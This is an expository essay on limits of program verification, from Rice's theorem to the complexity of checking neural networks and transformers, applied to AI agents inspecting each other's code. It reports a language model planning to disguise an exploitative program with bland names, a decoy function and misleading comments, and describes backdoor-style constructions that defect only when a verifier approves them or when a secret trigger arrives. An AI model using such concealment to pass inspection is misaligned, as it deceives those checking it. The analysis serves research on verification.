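# Limits on verifying what a program will do, and what they mean for agreements between AIs

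## What it means for one program to check another

Program verification is the branch of computer science concerned with establishing what a program will do before it runs. Its users are mostly engineers working on software that controls aircraft or transfers money. Game theorists and AI researchers have added a case in which one program inspects another's code and acts on what it finds. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, cite work on this idea going back to 1984. They expect it to matter for AI agents, whose source code might be available to other agents.

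People writing about advanced AI often use the idea more loosely. The essay *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* describes "checking each other's source codes" as a common shorthand for AI systems understanding one another's workings, either directly or through a trusted third party. The shorthand covers several separate problems, which are easier to see in a concrete case.

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, run the logistics of two shipping firms. They consider a deal in which each will send the other its daily figures on port delays, and neither will ever pass the other's figures to a third party. Each shows the other its code. Each needs to know whether the other will ever break the ban on sharing figures with a third party.

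### Text and behaviour

A program is a text that a machine can execute. Its input is whatever it receives when it runs (for B, an incoming message and the stored figures), and its output is what it sends back. For simplicity, let the output be C (cooperate) if the reply keeps the clause and D (defect) if it breaks the clause.

"Text" here includes more than ordinary software. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) also counts model weights, company bylaws and constitutions as programs. One objection, raised in *Joey Marcellino's Shortform*, is that the "source code" of a very capable AI will probably be a neural network, a huge array of numbers set by training, and proving anything about it may be computationally out of reach. Someone replying on the same page doubts that AIs will keep that form indefinitely. The definitions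 that follow apply to a neural network as much as to ten lines of Python, though the work of checking them differs enormously.

A behavioural property, also called a semantic property, depends only on what a program outputs for each input. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) has the formal version. Write φₑ for the function that program e computes. A property P is behavioural if, for all programs e and f,

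φₑ ≃ φ_f ⇒ (P(e) ⇔ P(f)),

where ≃ means that the two programs finish on the same inputs and give the same outputs when they do. Same behaviour, same verdict. "Never outputs D" is behavioural. "Has fewer than fifty lines" is not, and neither is "answers within a second", because two programs can agree on every output while one of them is much slower.

Some properties of the text are very easy to check. Take "contains the word *defect*", and two programs of three lines each:

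```
def reply(message):
    note = "never defect"
    return "C"
```

```
def reply(message):
    move = chr(68)
    return move
```

A text search flags the first program, which always cooperates, and passes the second, which always defects, since character 68 in ASCII is the letter D. The search is fast and always correct about whether the word appears, but the word's presence doesn't determine whether a program will keep the deal.

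Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) suggested such checks in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, where they asked a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to write programs that would read an opponent's code and cooperate with similar ones. In their prompt, they proposed comparing how often "DEFECT" and "COOPERATE" appear, and perhaps cooperating with very short programs on the assumption that they are simple. Over ten runs, the resulting programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. But both sides had the same instructions, and nobody was trying to cheat. The second program above would have done well against those heuristics.

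### Inspectors and their errors

An inspector is a procedure that takes a program's code and outputs "accept" or "reject" for a stated property. It is sound if it never accepts a program that lacks the property, and complete if it accepts every program that has it. Soundness or completeness alone is trivial to achieve, because an inspector that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

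Working tools usually give up completeness. A Java compiler rejects a program unless it can establish that each local variable has a value before the program reads it, so it rejects some programs that would have run without trouble. Cooper and colleagues make the same trade in one of their constructions, where they need to know whether a program's output depends on a private list of random numbers. That question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in all cases. This follows from Rice's theorem, which covers every behavioural property that some programs have and others lack. They instead test whether the program reads the list at all. The test is sound because a program's output cannot depend on numbers it never reads, but it also rejects programs that read the numbers and discard them.

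The software literature sometimes swaps the meanings of "sound" and "complete". SEI, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, calls an analysis tool complete if it finds every violation of a guideline and sound if it raises no false alarms. Lecture slides by Yannis Smaragdakis of the University of Athens define soundness as "analysis claim implies truth", so its meaning depends on what the tool claims. An inspector claims that a program is fine, so it is sound if it lets no bad program through, while a bug finder claims that a program is faulty, so it is sound if it raises no false alarms.

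### Four questions about B's code

When A looks at B's code, four things are in doubt:

1. Does the code have the property?
2. Can the inspector find that out in time?
3. Is this the code that will run?
4. Does the clause say what the parties meant?

Whether the code has the property is a mathematical fact, even if nobody can find the answer. That fact depends on the programming language as well as the program's text. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) shows two factorial programs, one in OCaml and one in Haskell, that match almost character for character. Given 30, the Haskell program returns the correct 33-digit number. The OCaml program returns 458793068007522304 because ordinary OCaml integers have a fixed size and the product overflows, an error that someone reading the code as plain algebra would miss.

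Even when a fact about a program can be proved, a checker may not find the proof in time. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof, at most k characters long, that its opponent will defect. If the opponent's entire code is an instruction to defect, the program still cooperates when k = 10, because no proof that short exists. When k is one billion, it finds the proof and defects. The mistake at k = 10 happens because the program cooperates by default when it finds no proof. Accepting by default when time runs out makes a checker unsound, since it can accept a program that will defect, while rejecting by default only makes it incomplete, since it can reject a program that would have cooperated.

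Neither of these questions addresses whether B will run the code it showed. In the model that Critch and colleagues use, each agent has a valid copy of its own source by definition, so the problem doesn't arise. Outside the model, which program a computer is running is a physical fact about that computer. B's owner could show one program and load another, or load the program it showed and replace it a week after the deal begins. In either case, a proof about the code A received would still be valid, but it wouldn't protect anyone.

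The clause itself can also be wrong, and an inspector checks a program against the clause as written. Bernardi and colleagues describe a UK breast cancer screening failure in which some older women never received the invitation to their last routine screening. According to estimates from 2018, the error may have shortened the lives of between 135 and 270 women. The final report on the incident traced it to a mismatch between how the national service specifications expressed age and how the IT system defined it. A program can match one definition exactly and still not do what people using the other one intended. Similarly, the clause in the shipping deal leaves unclear whether B's parent company is a third party, and whether B passes on A's figures if it sells a forecast computed from them.

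### Who wrote the program

How hard it is to check B's code also depends on who or what wrote it, so results about code from one kind of author do not automatically apply to code from another.

An inspector for arbitrary programs has to give the right answer on every program anyone could submit, including those nobody would ever have a reason to write. The classical impossibility results concern this task, but they don't rule out inspectors that do well on the programs people actually write, and such inspectors exist. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave language models 239 strategies from a public library of game-playing programs and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They got the correct answers by running the programs. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time with the class names masked and 84% with every identifier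 scrambled. Newer models would surely score higher than o4-mini, which dates from 2025. But a high score on a library does not make a model a sound inspector, and the people who wrote these programs were not trying to mislead a reader.

An adversary may write its program to mislead the inspector. In another of Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments, a model instructed to deceive when that was to its advantage planned a program that would predict its opponent's next move and exploit it. The model planned to hide the prediction step behind bland function names, add a decoy function that looked like a simple rule, and describe the program in comments as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". The finished program kept one or two bland names but dropped the decoy, so it was poorly disguised. The attempt still shows how an adversary changes the inspector's task. An inspector's average performance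 matters little when the adversary chooses the program on which the inspector fails.

In the third case, the program's author wants it to pass inspection. If B's developers want the deal, they can write B in a restricted language, keep the part that handles A's figures small, or attach a proof that the clause holds. The inspector then only has to check the proof, and it rejects any program that lacks a valid one. This excludes many honest programs, but B's developers can make sure that theirs is not one of them. A does not need to know whether the developers are honest, provided that the proof system is sound, because nobody can then produce a valid proof of a false statement.

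### How much work a check takes

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them, or to check an answer, grows with n, the length of the input. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is bounded by a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. NP contains those in which every "yes" has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, even if the certificate is hard to find. coNP contains those in which every "no" has such a certificate. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. EXPSPACE raises the memory limit to an exponential amount, meaning 2 raised to a polynomial in n.

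If B always answers quickly and accepts only messages up to a fixed length, whether B ever breaks the clause is an NP question, and the certificate is a message that makes B break it. One such message also refutes the claim that B always keeps the clause, so checking that claim is a coNP question, and the claim may have no equally short proof.

P is contained in both NP and coNP, and both of those are contained in PSPACE, which is strictly smaller than EXPSPACE. Whether P equals NP is still open, despite a very surprising recent result on a related question. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in October that an OpenAI model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3SAT, a standard NP problem about satisfying logical formulas, takes exponential time. The new algorithm takes roughly exp(n/√log n) time, where n is the number of variables. That grows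 more slowly than an exponential but faster than any polynomial, so it does not put 3SAT in P.

For programs of bounded size and running time, theorists often work with circuits, which are fixed networks of logic gates with a set number of input bits. An inspector could in principle test a circuit on every input, but a circuit with 100 input bits has about 10³⁰ possible inputs, and testing them at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years.

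A one-way function, a tool from cryptography, is easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Multiplying two very large primes is the standard candidate. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P differs from NP. If they do exist, a developer can write a program that defects only when it receives a message that the function turns into one particular number. Anyone who reads the code can see that number, but the code doesn't contain the message, and working it out from the number is infeasible.

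### What a wrong answer costs

The standard model of the temptation to break a deal is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. With the usual payoffs, which Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also use, the outcomes are as follows, A's payoff first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

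A does better by defecting whatever B does, getting 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each, though both would have preferred the 3 each they would get by cooperating. This argument depends only on the order of the four payoffs. Reading code changes this because A's choice can then depend on B's program. This is the case in a program game, where each player submits a program that reads the other players' programs before acting.

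The table also shows how accurate an inspector needs to be. Suppose B's program is either honest, cooperating exactly when A does, or dishonest, always defecting, and that after the inspection A thinks it is honest with probability p. If A accepts the program and cooperates, it can expect 3p. If it rejects the program and defects, it gets 1 whether or not B is honest. Accepting is better when p is above one third, so a fairly poor inspector is good enough for a deal like this. But if A would lose 1,000 by cooperating with a defector, instead of getting nothing, it should accept only if p is above about 99.8%. An inspector that is usually right about ordinary programs will rarely justify that much confidence in a program written by a stranger.

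## Rice's theorem and what it rules out

A's developers cannot build an inspector that works on whatever code another firm sends, always gives an answer, and is never wrong, however much computing time it has. This follows from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation.

Rice's theorem covers every non-trivial behavioural property, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no algorithm can read a program's code and, for every program, finish and correctly answer whether the program has the property. "Never outputs D" is such a property, because a program that always returns C has it and one that always returns D lacks it.

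### The proof

The halting problem asks whether a given program, run on a given input, ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm answers this correctly for every program and input. Rice's theorem follows because any algorithm that always correctly decided whether a program's behavior has a nontrivial property (one that some programs have and others lack) could be used to solve the halting problem.

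Take any program M and any input w, and write a new program:

```
def t(message):
    M(w)            # run M on w, ignore the result
    return "D"
```

If M halts on w, then t reaches its last line and outputs D, whatever the message. If M runs forever, t never outputs anything. A perfect inspector would therefore reject t if M halts on w and accept t if it doesn't. The inspector only reads t's code, so we could use it to find out whether M halts on w without running t. Since no algorithm solves the halting problem, a perfect inspector cannot exist.

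The same argument works for any other non-trivial behavioural property. A program that hangs on every input either has the property or lacks it. Let b be a program for which the opposite is true, and let t be a program that runs M on w and then does whatever b does. Correctly deciding whether t has the property would again settle whether M halts on w.

The same limit applies even if B must reply to every message. Let t run M on w for as many steps as the message has characters, then output D if M has halted and C if it hasn't. This version always replies, and it outputs D for some message if and only if M halts on w.

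### A program that runs its own inspector

The proof shows that every inspector fails somewhere. For an inspector that A has published and that always answers, anyone can write down a program on which it fails:

```
def reply(message):
    if inspector(my_code) == "accept":
        return "D"
    return "C"
```

Here `my_code` is the full text of this program. If the inspector accepts it, the program always outputs D, so the inspector has approved a program that breaks the clause. If the inspector rejects it, the program always outputs C and keeps the clause. A sound inspector must therefore reject this program, even though it complies.

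It may look suspicious that a program can contain its own text. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 guarantees that it can. In the form that Alpay and Alakkad (2025), in *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency*, give, for every computable function g that turns program codes into program codes, there is a program ê with

φ_ê = φ_g(ê).

Let g(e) be the program that runs the inspector on e, outputs D if the inspector accepts, and outputs C if it rejects. Then ê behaves exactly like a program that runs the inspector on ê. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) points out a more practical way for a running program to get its own code, which is to copy it out of the computer's memory. The paper's version of the construction alters an ordinary AI model but leaves most of its outputs unchanged. The altered model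 runs the verifier on its own code and, if the verifier approves it, gives a forbidden output on at least one input.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, use a similar program to argue that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. Anyone who assumes that the inspector is sound can prove in a few lines that the self-referential program complies, but the inspector can never accept it. The paper's definition of "human-level" is demanding, since a system fails it by missing a single case that a human can prove.

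If A's developers add the program to a list of exceptions, the same construction works against the amended inspector, because it is a new program. No finite list would be enough. If a sound inspector wrongly rejected only finitely many programs, listing them as exceptions would make it perfect, which is impossible.

Allowing some error doesn't remove the problem. Panigrahy and Sharan consider a system that always finishes and may randomize its answers, as long as its probability of answering "halts" is within 0.25 of the program's true probability of halting. They show that any such system must always abstain on some program that halts with probability at least 0.99.

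For the shipping deal, this causes only modest practical problems. B's developers have no reason to write a program that runs A's inspector on itself, and if the inspector rejects their code for some other reason, they can rewrite it. But A cannot treat a rejection as evidence of bad faith.

### Inspectors that outrun their subjects

The self-referential program must finish running the inspector before it can act on the result, so it always takes longer than the inspector does. Panigrahy and Sharan use this to prove a theorem about time limits. Their program uses the inspector to check whether the program itself will halt within T steps. If the inspector outputs "no", the program halts at once. Otherwise, it loops forever.

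Let c be the small number of steps that the program spends outside its call to the inspector. If the inspector answered "does not halt in time" in fewer than T − c steps, the program would halt before step T and the answer would be wrong. An accurate inspector that stops in fewer than T − c steps must therefore abstain, even though the program doesn't halt in time and there is a short proof that it doesn't.

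The argument doesn't apply to an inspector that has more time than the program it inspects. Suppose the deal requires B to reply within a billion steps, and a wrapper around B sends C if B hasn't replied by then. If A's inspector takes a trillion steps, B cannot run it to the end, so B has to choose a reply without the verdict.

With a fixed limit like this, "never outputs D" becomes decidable. B can read only a limited amount of any message in a billion steps, so there are finitely many cases, and A could in principle run B on all of them, though in practice there may be far too many. The program that runs M for one step per character shows that the property is undecidable again if the time limit grows with the length of the message. Two AIs that inspect each other also cannot both have more time than the other.

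### Questions the theorem does not cover

Rice's theorem depends on several assumptions, and a question that drops one of them may have an answer that an algorithm can find.

| Assumption | A question outside the theorem |
|---|---|
| The inspector must handle every program | Does this particular program ever output D? |
| Time, memory and message length have no limit | Does B output D within a billion steps on a message of at most 100 characters? |
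| The property is behavioural | Does B's code contain an instruction to open a network connection? |
| The inspector must be sound and complete | Can the inspector establish that B never outputs D, and reject B if it can't? |

Limiting only the messages does not make the problem decidable. If there is no limit on how long B can run, no algorithm can decide, for every program B, whether B outputs D in reply to the single message "hello".

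Every real computer has limited memory. A machine with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states, so if it runs for more than 2^m steps without finishing or taking in new input, it has repeated a state and will never finish. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) uses Rice's theorem to argue that nobody can certify the alignment of arbitrary AI systems, but accepts that the theorem does not apply to deployed language models with a fixed context window and finite numerical precision. For those models, the paper relies on results about how long checking takes.

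Melo and colleagues observe that even if a language model always halts, an agent that keeps calling it in a loop may not. Limiting the loop to a fixed number of calls restores the guarantee of halting.

### Waiting longer for an answer

Rice's theorem concerns inspectors that always answer. A might settle for one that eventually accepts every program with the property and never accepts any other, but may run forever instead of rejecting. The Rice-Shapiro theorem limits this kind of inspector too.

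If such an inspector exists for a behavioural property, a program has the property exactly when some finite part of its behaviour has it. A finite part is a finite list of messages and replies, treated as the behaviour of a program that gives those replies and hangs on every other message.

"Outputs D at least once" meets this condition, since one message with the reply D is enough. To confirm it, A can run B on one message for one step, then on two messages for two steps each, and so on until a D appears. If B ever outputs D, this search will find it.

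"Never outputs D" does not meet the condition. A program that hangs on every message never outputs D, and its behaviour is the empty list. Every program's behaviour includes the empty list, so if the property met the condition, every program would have it, including the one that always outputs D. No sound inspector can therefore confirm every program that complies, however long it waits, although A can find every violation by waiting long enough.

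The theorem also limits what can be proved. An inspector could go through all proofs in order of length and accept B when it finds one showing that B never outputs D. If every compliant program had such a proof, this inspector would be the kind that the theorem rules out. So in any sound proof system, some compliant programs can't be proved compliant.

A stronger clause, "replies C to every message", is harder to verify. A cannot always confirm compliance, because no finite list of replies proves that B will reply C to every message. A cannot always confirm a violation either, because B might violate the clause by never replying, and A may be unable to tell whether a reply is missing or just slow.

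### Reading another agent's code

*Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the theorem to challenge the idea that AIs could learn about each other from source code. It discusses Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about blackmail by a future AI. The threat supposedly depends on one agent working out the other's decision theory, the method by which it chooses actions. The post suggests that Rice's theorem makes this impossible, even between identical copies.

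The replies identify the main mistake. One commenter points out that the theorem doesn't stop anyone from proving things about specific programs, such as one containing only `return 0`, which plainly halts. Another mentions languages such as Coq, whose type system accepts only programs that halt. A third says the argument proves too much, because it would imply that nobody can show anything about any program.

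The argument has two more problems. An agent can recognise an identical copy by comparing the two texts, which is not a behavioural question, and identical programs give identical outputs when they receive the same inputs. It is also unclear whether having a certain decision theory is a behavioural property. If it depends on how a program reaches its choices, two programs could always act alike and still have different decision theories, and then Rice's theorem wouldn't apply.

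The post does support the narrower conclusion that an agent cannot count on reading every other agent correctly, especially one written to defeat the first agent's inspector.

### Containing a superintelligence

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies a proof much like the one for "never outputs D" to AI safety. It describes a program that runs an arbitrary Turing machine T on an input I and then calls a routine named HarmHumans(). The program harms people exactly when T halts on I, so the paper correctly concludes that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program on that input will cause harm.

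To extend this to superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, and that it has an explicit operation for harming humans. They conclude that containment is "incomputable". The Max Planck Society presented the result to the public under an even more sweeping title, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*.

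In February 2021, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre in Cambridge, published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, which accepts the mathematics but disputes the conclusion. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, engineers care about the particular program in front of them, and they could design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines.

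Even an AI that runs arbitrary programs can be provably safe in a given respect. For example, a program could run any other program it receives, with a filter on its only output channel that changes every D to a C. It can simulate a universal Turing machine, but it never outputs D. Melo and colleagues propose a design of this kind, in which a judging function checks each output and substitutes an acceptable one if the check fails. The difficult part, which Rice's theorem has no bearing on, is writing a judging function that detects real harm, since the harm a message does depends on facts about the world as well as on its text.

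Alfonseca and colleagues accept that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, but they think those restrictions would make it useless for a superintelligence that must deal with problems like epidemics and climate change. That is a prediction about engineering that doesn't follow from their theorem. They also write that the best case is a small but positive error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful. But those errors could all be rejections of harmless machines, so the theorem doesn't force anyone to accept a harmful one.

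CSER is probably too optimistic in claiming that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of busy beavers, the Turing machines that write the most symbols before halting for their number of internal states. The record-holder with five states runs for 47,176,870 steps. When they wrote, about 40 other five-state machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. Particular programs can be analyzed, but even tiny ones may take decades.

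Recent papers differ in how far they take the theorem. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that no procedure can soundly and completely certify that a system has artificial general intelligence, and that self-improvement schemes based on self-certification are therefore "ill-posed". However, such a scheme could use a sound but incomplete test and miss some real improvements. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) more cautiously cites undecidability as a reason not to expect a general procedure for certifying alignment, while noting that these worst-case results leave room for restricted systems that are easy to verify.

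### Finite hardware and systems that change

Melo and colleagues respond to undecidability by proposing AI systems that always halt, which people could check. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that restricting AI to finite, halting systems is not enough. The argument uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the first-order sentences that are true in every finite structure. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations among them, and a first-order sentence is built from those relations with words like "and", "not", "for every object" and "some object".

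The proof again starts from the halting problem. For any Turing machine M, one can write a sentence describing a table of M's memory at each moment from start to halt. The sentence is true of some finite table exactly when M halts. Gumbau Mezquita infers that no general algorithm can certify safety across all finite hardware configurations.

That inference is correct, but Gumbau Mezquita also accepts that safety on any fixed finite structure is decidable. The obstacle appears only when the configurations have no maximum size. If A and B agree on a cap for B's hardware, there are finitely many configurations to check, although the number may be enormous. Even without a cap, people can prove particular facts for every size at once, as when they prove that a sorting program works on lists of any length.

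Gumbau Mezquita's other main result concerns programs that rewrite themselves. Let Φ be a rule that turns each program x into its modified version Φ(x). Under certain conditions on Φ and the safety property, no algorithm can decide for every x whether x and Φ(x) are both safe or both unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can decide whether a program known to be safe now will still be safe after its next modification, and that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing.

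This conclusion doesn't follow, as Gumbau Mezquita's own example shows. The property in it is "gives an output on every input", and Φ turns each program into one that gives an output on at most one input. Every program that has the property loses it at the next step, so anyone who knows that a program has it can predict the outcome with certainty. The undecidability comes entirely from not knowing whether the original program had the property.

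Other modifications can be unpredictable, such as one that switches on code the original certificate never covered. But a system can keep changing indefinitely and stay certified. If every update must leave B's output filter in place, B will never output D, however much the rest of its code changes. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the theorem may not apply when the system can make only certain kinds of modification, though this restriction would somewhat reduce its capacity for self-improvement.

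Gumbau Mezquita also claims that any practical verifier can be fooled indefinitely if it approves systems whose observed behaviour is correct. The proof constructs a system that behaves well on the finitely many inputs the verifier observes and badly on all others. This works against a verifier that only observes behaviour, but not against one that reads the code, where a rule for behaving well on a short list of inputs might be easy to see.

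Agarwal's argument that a limited number of tests cannot certify alignment has the same gap. Its main example is a classifier that takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold θ. The classifier counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Classifiers with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values. A tester who never tries one of those inputs cannot tell the two classifiers apart, but an inspector with access to the code can read θ.

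## How hard checking is when programs are finite

If B's message length and running time have fixed limits, Rice's theorem doesn't apply to B, because A could in principle run B on every possible message. But each extra bit of message length doubles the number of possible messages, so A needs to know whether any method is much faster than trying them all.

Complexity theorists judge how hard a problem is by comparing it with other problems. A problem is hard for a class such as NP if a fast (polynomial-time) algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class. A hard problem that also belongs to the class is called complete for it. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to complete inspectors.

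### Circuits

Suppose B is a circuit with one output bit, 1 for D and 0 for C. Deciding whether B never outputs D is coNP-complete. The problem is in coNP because a single message that makes B output D proves that the answer is no. It is hard because a circuit can encode other hard problems. For example, a school might want to fit its exams into three time slots so that no student has two exams at once. A programmer could write a circuit that takes a timetable as input and outputs D exactly when the timetable has no clashes. That circuit never outputs D if and only if no timetable works, so a fast method for checking circuits would also solve the school's problem. The same construction works for every NP problem, because a programmer can turn the procedure that checks its certificates into a circuit that outputs D for the valid ones.

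An inspector that is sound, complete and fast on every circuit therefore exists if and only if P equals NP. Similarly, if every compliant circuit had a short proof of compliance that was quick to check, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

Properties other than "never" are also hard to check. Borchert and Stephan (1996), in *Looking for an Analogue of Rice's Theorem in Complexity Theory*, studied counting properties, which depend only on how many inputs make a circuit output 1, such as "none", "at most ten" or "an even number". They proved that every non-trivial counting property is UP-hard. UP contains the NP problems in which every "yes" has exactly one certificate. One such problem is deciding whether a number has a prime factor below some limit, where the certificate is the list of all its prime factors in increasing order. A fast inspector for any non-trivial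 counting property could therefore be used to factor large numbers and break encryption that depends on factoring being infeasible.

The proof uses a number a such that circuits that output 1 on exactly a inputs have the property and circuits that do so on exactly a + 1 inputs lack it, or the other way round. Given any circuit c that outputs 1 on at most one input, we can build a larger circuit that outputs 1 on a extra inputs and otherwise behaves like c. The larger circuit outputs 1 on a inputs if c never does, and on a + 1 inputs if c does once. An inspector for the property can distinguish these cases, and so can determine whether c ever outputs 1. Every UP problem can be written as this question about such a circuit.

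Hemaspaandra and Rothe, in *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem*, explain that a counting property is coNP-hard if only finitely many counts satisfy it, as with "none" or "at most ten", and NP-hard if all but finitely many do, as with "at least one". For the rest, such as "an even number", they strengthened the original result to cover NP problems in which every "yes" has at most some constant number of certificates. They also point out that every non-trivial counting property is hard for NP or coNP if the reduction may use random choices.

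Unlike Rice's theorem, these results don't extend to all behavioural properties. For example, replying C to the all-zeros message is a behavioural property that some circuits have and others don't, but A can check for it with one run. Finite programs are easy to check for properties that concern a few known messages, but checking can be hard when a property depends on every possible message.

### Neural networks

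The simplest neural networks consist of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and, in the common ReLU design, replaces a negative result with zero. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives a network with three such units that computes the larger of two numbers exactly. A second network in the same lecture notes has the same shape but less tidy weights, such as 0.33 and 1.13. Its output is close to the larger number for some inputs: 3.049 for 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. For −5 and −10, however, working through its weights gives about 5.07, when the larger number is −5.

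The inputs to these networks can be any real numbers, so nobody can try them all. But each unit is either "on", passing its sum along, or "off", outputting zero. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is a linear function, and standard methods can quickly check whether any input with that pattern breaks the rule. The number of patterns can double with each added unit, so a thousand units could have 2^1000. A ReLU network can imitate a circuit, so checking the network can be as hard as checking the circuit. For example, a unit that computes x + y − 1 acts as an AND gate when x and y are 0 or 1. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate even a simple property is NP-complete, a result that Großmann cites among the limits on verifying alignment.

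The next step up is checking systems that keep running. Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses rules about the order of events, such as "after B receives A's figures, it never sends a message to a third party". A. Prasad Sistla and Edmund Clarke proved in 1985 that checking a finite-state system against an LTL rule is PSPACE-complete. Checking is harder here partly because the shortest sequence of events that breaks a rule can be exponentially long compared with the rule.

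### Transformers

Language models use an architecture called the transformer, which handles text of varying length. At each position in the text, a mechanism called attention gives each of the other positions a score and combines information from them according to the scores. Theorists often study a simplified version, unique-hard attention, in which each position takes information from the single position with the highest score.

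*Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete. Deciding whether two such transformers accept the same texts is also EXPSPACE-complete. If "accepts" means "outputs D", A faces the first problem.

The proof uses the fact that small transformers can count very high. Consider a transformer that accepts only texts listing the binary numbers in order: 0000#0001#0010# and so on up to 1111#. At each #, it finds the previous # and checks that the number has gone up by one. With N-bit numbers, the shortest accepted text has 2^N entries, but the transformer's size grows only polynomially with N. The proof then arranges many such lists as the rows of a grid and has the transformer check each row against the one before. This gives small transformers whose shortest accepted text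 has more than 2^(2^N) symbols. For N = 10, 2^(2^N) has 309 digits.

No polynomial-time inspector exists for these transformers, whether or not P equals NP, because EXPSPACE is strictly larger than P. But real language models use softmax attention, which gives every position some weight. Unique-hard attention can do everything that softmax attention can do at fixed numerical precision, so softmax models might be easier to check. The paper leaves open how compactly softmax models can express such long counts.

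*The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary softmax transformer with no limit on precision accepts at least one text. This holds even if the transformer has only two attention layers and no information about word order. The proof relies on Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a method to decide whether a polynomial equation has a whole-number solution. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such method exists.

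A transformer can evaluate a polynomial by counting letters. For the equation x² − 2y² = 1, x can be the number of a's in a text and y the number of b's. Attention that gives every position equal weight computes an average, so the transformer can get the fraction of letters that are a's. To multiply that fraction by itself, it keeps the fraction at each position that holds an a, puts zero everywhere else, and averages again. Repeating such steps and adding the results gives any polynomial, up to a scaling factor that doesn't affect whether the equation holds. The transformer for this equation accepts "aaabb" because 3² − 2·2² = 1. In general, such a transformer accepts some text if and only if its equation has a solution.

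### Fixing the context length

Deployed language models have a maximum context length, and this changes the answer. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied the case where the text can have at most n symbols. If a transformer accepts some text that short, the text itself is a certificate, and running the transformer once checks it. So for any transformer that runs in polynomial time, "accepts some text" is in NP and "never outputs D" is in coNP. They also proved that the first problem is NP-complete for classes that include a certain kind of hard attention.

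The calculation treats a context of n symbols as an input of size n. If the problem statement instead gives the limit as a number, a context of a million symbols takes seven digits to write down, and the certificate is exponentially longer than the problem. The same question is then complete for NEXPTIME, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that can be checked in exponential time. Fixing the precision instead of the length also makes the problem decidable, but it is NEXPTIME-hard if any positional encoding is allowed.

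These results follow a pattern. The longer the shortest forbidden input can be, the harder it is to find out whether one exists:

| Program | Does it ever break the rule? | Shortest input that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit or ReLU network | NP-complete | Has a fixed number of entries |
| Finite-state system with an LTL rule | PSPACE-complete | Can be exponentially long |
| Unique-hard-attention transformer | EXPSPACE-complete | Can be doubly exponentially long |
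| Softmax transformer, unlimited precision | Undecidable | Has no computable limit |
| Transformer with a fixed context | In NP | Fits in the context |

A fixed context still leaves a huge number of cases. With a vocabulary of 100,000 symbols and a context of only 1,000 symbols, there are 10^5000 possible texts. But because the context is fixed, if B can break the clause, there is a text short enough to send in a message that makes B break it. A's developers could show that text to anyone, including B's owner, who could confirm the violation by running B on it once.

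### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

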